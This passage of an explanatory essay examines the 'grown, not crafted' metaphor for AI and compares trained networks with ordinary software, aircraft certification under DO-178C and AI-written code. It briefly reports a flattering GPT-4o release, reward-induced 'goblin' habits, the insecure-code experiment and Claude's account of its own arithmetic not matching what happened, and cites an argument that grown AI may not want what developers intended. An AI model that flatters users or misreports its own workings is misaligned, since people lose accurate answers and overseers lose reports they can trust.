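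Researchers can also repeat training exactly, at least in principle, as anyone can check with Karpathy's microgpt. Two real colonies, by contrast, never start from exactly the same cells. So a network's details are unpredictable only in that nobody knows a quicker way to find them than to run the training, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model.

Training also has an explicit objective, the loss or reward, whereas no one writes an objective for a bacterial colony. Luo and colleagues showed that branching helps colonies grow when food is scarce, and Golding and colleagues discuss a principle by which the fastest-growing pattern prevails. But evolution shaped the bacteria long before anyone grew them in a dish. A developer can change a training objective, as OpenAI did when it removed the reward that had led to the goblins.

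Nearly every cell in a bacterial colony carries the same DNA, which contains tested instructions for moving, feeding and dividing, and a biologist can change one gene in all the cells at once. A network trained from scratch has no genome and starts from random numbers. Its parameters are perhaps the closest thing it has to DNA, but they are the result of training, not instructions that were there to direct it.

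Olah's note matches the parts of a model to biology only loosely. One analogy compares the weights to DNA, and another compares them to a body. A third compares neurons to genes, and a fourth treats the whole model as an ecosystem in which features compete like species. Olah asked readers to take these comparisons "with a big grain of salt" and used them only to suggest research.

Colonies also differ from language models in that biologists understand them rather well, which makes them look like a poor example. Biologists know why branches form, and a few equations with two adjustable concentrations reproduce the main patterns. No one can explain the position of every branch, but hardly anyone needs to, because the position has no function. In a language model, the details that nobody can explain determine what it writes, so a mathematical model of its average loss leaves out nearly everything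 its users care about.

### What people use the metaphor for

Researchers who use the metaphor draw different lessons from it. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, speaking to Quanta Magazine, compared a language model to a tomato plant that someone has watered and weeded: "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" His point is that developers can produce capable models without understanding how they work, just as a gardener can reliably grow tomatoes without knowing any plant biology. He is fairly optimistic, and thinks researchers are well ahead of where they were five years ago.

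Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, draw a much darker conclusion. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a chapter titled "Grown, Not Crafted", they argue that engineers understand the process that produces an AI but not the mind that results, and so cannot ensure it wants what they intended. The insecure-code experiment supports part of this, since the training had an effect nobody intended. But the metaphor does not imply that people cannot control what they grow. Farmers have bred gentler animals and more productive plants for thousands of years. Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments to show that AI will be different, and they offer some, mainly about systems more intelligent than people.

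In the December post *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, Ruby (2026) mainly compares developing AI to breeding. Ruby defines technology as whatever people have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes dogs but not wolves. An engineer who built a car could explain every part of it, given enough time. Ruby groups AI with wheat and horses, although it may look more like a technology of the car's kind because people use it through apps.

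The comparison with breeding avoids one weakness of the comparison with a bacterial colony, because breeders select for something, as training does. But a breeder starts with an animal that already works and can only choose among the variations that turn up, whereas a training program calculates, for each parameter, which direction of change would reduce the loss.

Trott has used the metaphor himself and has mixed feelings about it. He likes that "grow" allows for a human role, since people say both that plants grow and that farmers grow them. The metaphor also quickly explains how someone can make a thing without fully understanding it. But it doesn't explain what people don't understand, or why. Trott notes that many things are harder to understand than a toaster, and that most of them, such as dark matter, do not grow.

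Trott prefers to say plainly that engineers don't always know why a model gains abilities they did not train it for, or how those abilities work. His version is less memorable than "grown, not made", but people can test it. If researchers work out how a model completes rhymes, for example, his statement will no longer be true of that ability, but the finding won't count against the metaphor.

Another objection is that describing AI systems as grown hides the decisions people made. Plants can grow without human help, but a language model exists only because people chose its data and training objective. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll made this argument about automated systems in general in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), before the growth metaphor became common. He held that the people who create and operate a system always decide that it is fit for some use, so they can always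 explain its design and purpose and measure its results. In his view, focusing on the machinery draws attention away from who has power over it.

The cases from OpenAI partly support Kroll. OpenAI decided to reward playful answers and to release the flattering GPT-4o despite testers' doubts, and both decisions can be explained without looking at any parameters. Amodei's footnote also lists developers' choices, though only broad ones, and leaves out reward signals and written instructions. But Kroll is answering a different question from interpretability researchers, who ask how the finished network produces its outputs.

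### Is this ignorance without precedent?

For most of history, people have depended on things they did not understand, which counts against Amodei's claim that the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Farmers in Mexico began turning a wild grass into maize about 9,000 years ago. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, so for nearly all of that time breeders changed the plant without knowing how it passed on its traits. They did the same with wheat, horses and dogs.

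Medicine also has many examples. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane explained how it reduces pain and inflammation in 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how these drugs make people unconscious. Trott includes anaesthesia among the things people understand less well than toasters.

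Amodei could reply that these cases are different because people did not make the part they failed to understand. Chemists made the aspirin molecule and knew its structure, but they did not know how it worked in the human body. Maize is a closer match because the unknown mechanism is inside the product, but early farmers inherited a working plant and altered it. The developers of a language model write the code themselves and start with random numbers.

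Machines of this kind have a small precedent. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used a computer program that imitates evolution to set the connections on a reconfigurable chip. The program tried many random arrangements, kept the best and varied them further, until it produced a circuit that could tell a high tone from a low one. This circuit used no more than 100 of the chip's logic cells and had no clock, which an engineer would normally have included. Some cells had no connection that could have affected the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. He could list every part of the device but could not say how it worked, though later analysis explained some of its behaviour.

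Amodei's footnote lists systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and cellular automata. Cellular automata are simple programs that update a grid of cells by fixed rules and can produce very complicated patterns. So he was not claiming that such ignorance never occurs. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that no earlier computing machine was so widely used while its makers knew so little about how it produced its results.

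Experience with crops and medicines also does not show that relying on a product nobody understands is safe. Doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects before governments withdrew it. Scientists identified a key part of the mechanism only in 2010. Farmers usually had generations to discover the faults of a new variety, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

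## Software practice, safety standards and programs nobody fully understands

Companies build trained networks into products that also contain a lot of ordinary code, and the same engineers often maintain both. They have decades of experience keeping large programs under control, so the points where their usual methods stop working for the networks help show how these differ from ordinary software.

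### Learned components in products

Programmers divide a large program into parts so that they can change one without disturbing the others. This is hard with learned components. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, summarizes the problem as "changing anything changes everything". Training adjusts all of a model's weights together, so if an engineer adds, removes or alters one input and retrains the model, the weights for every other input may change too.

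In one example from Sculley and colleagues, a company is replacing its old product numbers with new ones and gives its model both. New products have only a new number, but the model keeps relying on the old numbers for some older products. A year later somebody stops filling in the old numbers, and the predictions for those products go wrong. In ordinary code, a compiler can trace dependencies between parts of the code. Sculley and colleagues found that tools for tracing dependencies between data were far less common.

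Correcting an error in the input data can make a trained model's decisions worse. Suppose a bank's data feed understates every income by 10 percent. The written loan program, with its limit of 30,000, then wrongly refuses people with large debts who earn between 30,000 and about 33,300. Correcting the feed solves this. But a model trained on the faulty incomes and on correct past decisions would have learned a limit of about 27,000. After the correction, it would wrongly accept people with large debts who earn between 27,000 and 30,000.

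Sculley and colleagues argued from experience at one company. Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, collected evidence more systematically at another, Microsoft. They interviewed 14 software engineers, most of them senior, and sent a questionnaire to 4,195 people on internal mailing lists about AI, of whom 551 replied.

They concluded that machine learning differs from earlier kinds of software in three ways. Data is harder to find, track and version than code. Adapting a model to a new use takes skills that many programmers lack, because nobody can edit the parameters "with a text editor". And models are hard to keep separate as modules. If a product contains several, each can affect how the others train and perform, even when their code is separate. Improving one can make the whole product worse, because the rest was tuned to the old version.

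Opacity is not one of the three, although some respondents suggested using simpler models or dividing a system into layers to make errors easier to trace. The survey is also limited because people chose whether to reply and described their own work.

Some of these difficulties have since eased. Amershi and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet take a model of English, add a separate model for ordering pizza and expect the two to work together. Today a developer can often get a general language model to take pizza orders by describing the job in plain English. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. It draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and survey answers about 86 agents that were in use or on trial. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model without training it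 further themselves.

But these developers depend on a component that another company can change. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent that worked with the old one, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) cites a measurement in which GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84 to 51 percent between its March and June 2023 versions. Updates to ordinary libraries also break programs, but a programmer can usually compare the two versions of the code and find the line responsible.

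Developers can read every word of a prompt and still not know how a model will respond to it. In interviews with 20 developers for *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), even those who had written dozens of prompts struggled to form a reliable picture of the model's behaviour. Developers can still investigate failures. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes how they look for patterns in a model's failures and form hypotheses about them, much as programmers do when debugging ordinary code.

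Most teams cope by limiting what the model can do. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68 percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 percent of teams relied on people to judge the results. One agent could read a company's systems and write bug reports, but could not change anything. Worden recommends a similar approach in principle, enclosing the network in a system that engineers understand so that it can do no harm whatever it produces. Pan and colleagues think their survey probably over-represents their own professional networks, and they analysed only systems in use or on trial, so the percentages may not hold for agents in general.

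### How engineers certify aircraft software

Aircraft makers have to show more than passing test results for their software. They follow the DO-178C standard, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same standard under the name ED-12C, and both American and European regulators accept it.

Engineers start with what the software must do on the aircraft and break this down into requirements detailed enough to program from. They link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and they link every piece of code back to a requirement.

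If the loan program were aircraft software, one requirement might be to refuse anyone with an income below 30,000 and a debt above 10,000. The engineers would link this requirement to the line that begins with "if" and to a set of tests. Suppose the program also contains a line that accepts anyone called Smith. The tests may miss it if no test applicant has that name. But the line has no link to a requirement, so the engineers must remove it or justify it. Links from the code back to the requirements help them find things that nobody asked the program to do.

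The amount of evidence depends on what a failure could cause. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects. At level C, the tests have to run every statement in the code. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Three tests would be enough for the loan rule:

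| Income | Debt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 15,000 | refuse |
| 35,000 | 15,000 | accept |
| 25,000 | 5,000 | accept |

The first two tests differ only in income and the first and third only in debt, so together they show that both conditions matter.

### Where a network breaks the chain

Engineers can write requirements for a trained network as a whole, test the network against them, and trace the code that does its multiplications and additions. But nobody can link an individual weight, such as 0.8 or −1.1, to a requirement, or show that no weight contributes to something like the rule about Smith. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace companies, add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage, much as Pei and colleagues found with line coverage.

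For some tasks the chain is weak from the start. A camera system may be required to recognise runways, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels count as a runway. Engineers therefore use a network, and the example pictures partly replace a detailed requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and an international industry committee propose to fill the gap with "learning assurance", evidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The engineers first specify what the network must do and what data it needs, such as which airports and weather conditions the pictures must cover. They record where the data came from, train the network, freeze its weights, and then test it on data it has not seen. After moving the network to the aircraft's computer, they check that it still behaves like the version they trained.

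An auditor can then trace any version of a network back to its data and its training run. Like OpenAI's explanation of the goblins, the trace may show how a weight got its value, but not what the weight does. EASA also asks for explanations that engineers and pilots can use, and expects extra safety measures where full insight into the network isn't possible.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works more case by case. It is concerned that the proposed industry standard focuses mainly on how engineers develop a network and too little on the finished product. It wants evidence about the trained model itself, such as how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

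Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such case, a small network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that suggests a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins and the FAA have agreed on what evidence would show that it meets the rules. However, the network is at level D, where DO-178C does not require engineers to trace code to detailed requirements. The agreement sets a precedent for approving networks, but it does not show how to do that tracing for a network.

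Mathematical proof can sometimes partly replace the backward links. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of small networks, each with 300 neurons, designed to prevent collisions between aircraft. Such a proof can rule out a particular unwanted behaviour for every input in a given range, but somebody first has to think of that behaviour. Tracing can expose a rule that nobody thought to look for, such as the one about Smith.

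The new standards are taking longer than planned. The industry committee is preparing one called ED-324/ARP6983. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025), a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C.

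EASA is developing its own rules at the same time. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Bailey reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also invited comments until August 12 on the third edition of its technical guidance, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. EASA has said it will not at first accept trained networks at levels A and B.

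### Programs nobody understands

Most software never goes through anything like DO-178C, and much of it is also opaque. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the problem in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote that teams had built many of the large systems then in use by adding to them for years. Often the original programmers had left, and nobody who remained understood the whole system.

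Weizenbaum saw two consequences. People were relying on decisions whose criteria nobody knew any longer. They could also add to the systems but not really reform them, because nobody understood them and any major change might stop them from working. He also quoted Marvin Minsky, who had written in 1967 that a programmer who keeps patching a half-understood program begins to hope, rather than know, that it will work.

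Much of this could describe a language model, but people wrote every line of the programs Weizenbaum had in mind. He made an exception for programs based on a strong theory, such as MACSYMA, which did algebra. In his view, then, a program was comprehensible because of the theory behind it, and human authorship was not enough.

Software has since grown far beyond what one person could read. In 2016, Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg of Google reported that the single repository holding most of the company's code had contained about two billion lines in nine million source files in January 2015. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need almost 280 years to finish. Google's staff and automated tools were making about 40,000 changes every working day.

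Programmers who work on a system this large often treat the rest of it much as people treat a neural network. They make a change, run the tests and see what breaks. A single change can also affect much of the system. Hyrum's law is the observation, by the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, that once software has enough users, somebody will come to depend on each of its behaviours, including the accidental ones.

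Ordinary software can also fail as suddenly and bafflingly as any chatbot. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $465 million in 45 minutes, a case Sculley and colleagues cite as a warning about obsolete code. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. On that server, a signal meant for the new code activated a function the firm had stopped using years earlier. Engineers who did not know the cause then removed the new code from the other seven servers, and the old function began running on those too.

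During the failure, Knight's engineers understood their trading system no better than developers understand a language model. Afterwards, the SEC could identify the function, the signal and the server involved, and explain what each had done. Nobody has explained a language model's mistake in comparable detail, down to the weights responsible and what each contributed.

Worden argues that engineers have always had a workable theory of the devices they build and that large networks are the first exception. Weizenbaum's programs and Google's code suggest otherwise, at least if one person has to know the theory. Worden's own example of a calculator that works from a huge table of unknown origin also counts against the idea that only trained systems lack such a theory. The calculator lacks one too, even though its program is ordinary code that anyone can read.

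### Code written by AI

People increasingly use AI to write ordinary code. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. These figures measure the quantity of code, and companies that sell coding tools have an interest in reporting large ones.

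An engineer can read a few lines of AI-written code before accepting them, but this becomes impractical at a larger scale. In July 2026, AI ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside web browsers, by rewriting its existing code in a new form. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, one person would need more than 33 working weeks to read them all.

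So the supervising engineer can't have checked every line by reading it, and had to rely heavily on other checks. A port is easier to check than most programs because the new version should do what the old one did, so engineers can test one against the other. Pan and colleagues also note that coding agents are unusual in having such quick checks, since a program either compiles and passes its tests or does not. A completely new program has no earlier version to compare it with, and tests can miss problems, as the rule about Smith showed.

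Code like this can go into use without anyone ever having understood it. The programs Weizenbaum described became incomprehensible over years, as their authors left and others made changes. An AI can produce a program of similar size in days, and there may be no human author to ask. The AI can describe its reasons, but as with Claude's account of how it adds, the description may not match what happened when it wrote the code.

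### A difference in kind or in degree?

One reply is that code, whoever wrote it, has named parts, separable modules and lines that people can change one at a time. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) points out that a full trace of all but the simplest program is as unreadable as a trace of a network. Code therefore has an advantage only if people can work with it at a higher level than the trace.

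Names help, but they aren't essential. If someone replaced "income" and "debt" in the loan program with "a" and "b", a reader could still see that the program refuses when a is below 30,000 and b is above 10,000. Specialists regularly work out what malicious programs do, even when every helpful name has been removed. Interpretability researchers also start without names and sometimes find good ones, as they did for the neuron that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. So far they have done this for small parts of large models, while a reader of unfamiliar code can start almost anywhere.

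Software is more modular than neural networks, but the difference is one of degree. Code that is supposed to be separate can still interact, as Knight's old function did with the new code, and Hyrum's law describes similar entanglements in general. However, programmers put boundaries into code on purpose and can repair them when they fail, whereas ordinary training doesn't favour boundaries between abilities. Claude used the same feature for adding numbers and for working out the dates of journals, and the habit of mentioning goblins spread from one ChatGPT personality to the others.

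Anyone with a network's parameters can also change them one at a time, but it is hard to know what a change will do. By contrast, if the bank wants to accept the applicant with an income of 25,000 and a debt of 15,000, a programmer can raise the debt limit in the written program from 10,000 to 16,000. This affects only people who earn less than 30,000 and owe between 10,000 and 16,000.

If an engineer raised the first weight in the loan network from 0.8 to 0.9, the applicant's score would rise from −0.14 to 0.16, and the network would accept the application. But the change would also raise the score of everyone else for whom the first unit is active. The score of someone with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 25,000 would rise from −0.23 to 0.25, so the network would accept that person too, although nobody intended this.

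The loan network is small enough for the engineer to calculate all these effects in advance, but in a language model, a single weight may contribute to thousands of unrelated answers. Researchers have had some success with larger edits. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But the next year, a study by Peter Hase and colleagues found that knowing where a fact seemed to be stored was little help in choosing which layer to edit. A line in a badly tangled program may also have effects that nobody foresees, so this too is partly a matter of degree. But the line at least states a condition and an action, and a programmer can search for everything that uses it.

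The difference between trained networks and other software is closest to a difference in kind when engineers try to trace each part to a requirement. They can give a reason for every line of a certified program, and the standard requires them to remove any line without one. They cannot give such a reason for any single weight in a network trained in the ordinary way, however small the network. Most software falls between these extremes, because people had reasons for its lines but did not always record them.

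AI-written code changes this part of the contrast most. Amodei's example was a delivery app's tipping button, which appears because a human specifically programmed it in. That is no longer literally true if Claude wrote the code. Somebody may have asked for the button, but no person chose the particular lines that produce it, and perhaps nobody at the company has read them. Like a model's weights, those lines came out of a process that nobody followed in detail.

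The line is still ordinary code. An engineer who wants to know why the button appears can find the condition that controls it, read it and change it, as if a colleague had written it. Engineers could also certify the code for an aircraft, because DO-178C allows code from an unapproved tool if they verify it as thoroughly as code written by hand. They would have to supply the missing reasons afterwards by linking each line to a requirement and removing any line without one, and at the speed of the Bun port they would fall behind on the first day.
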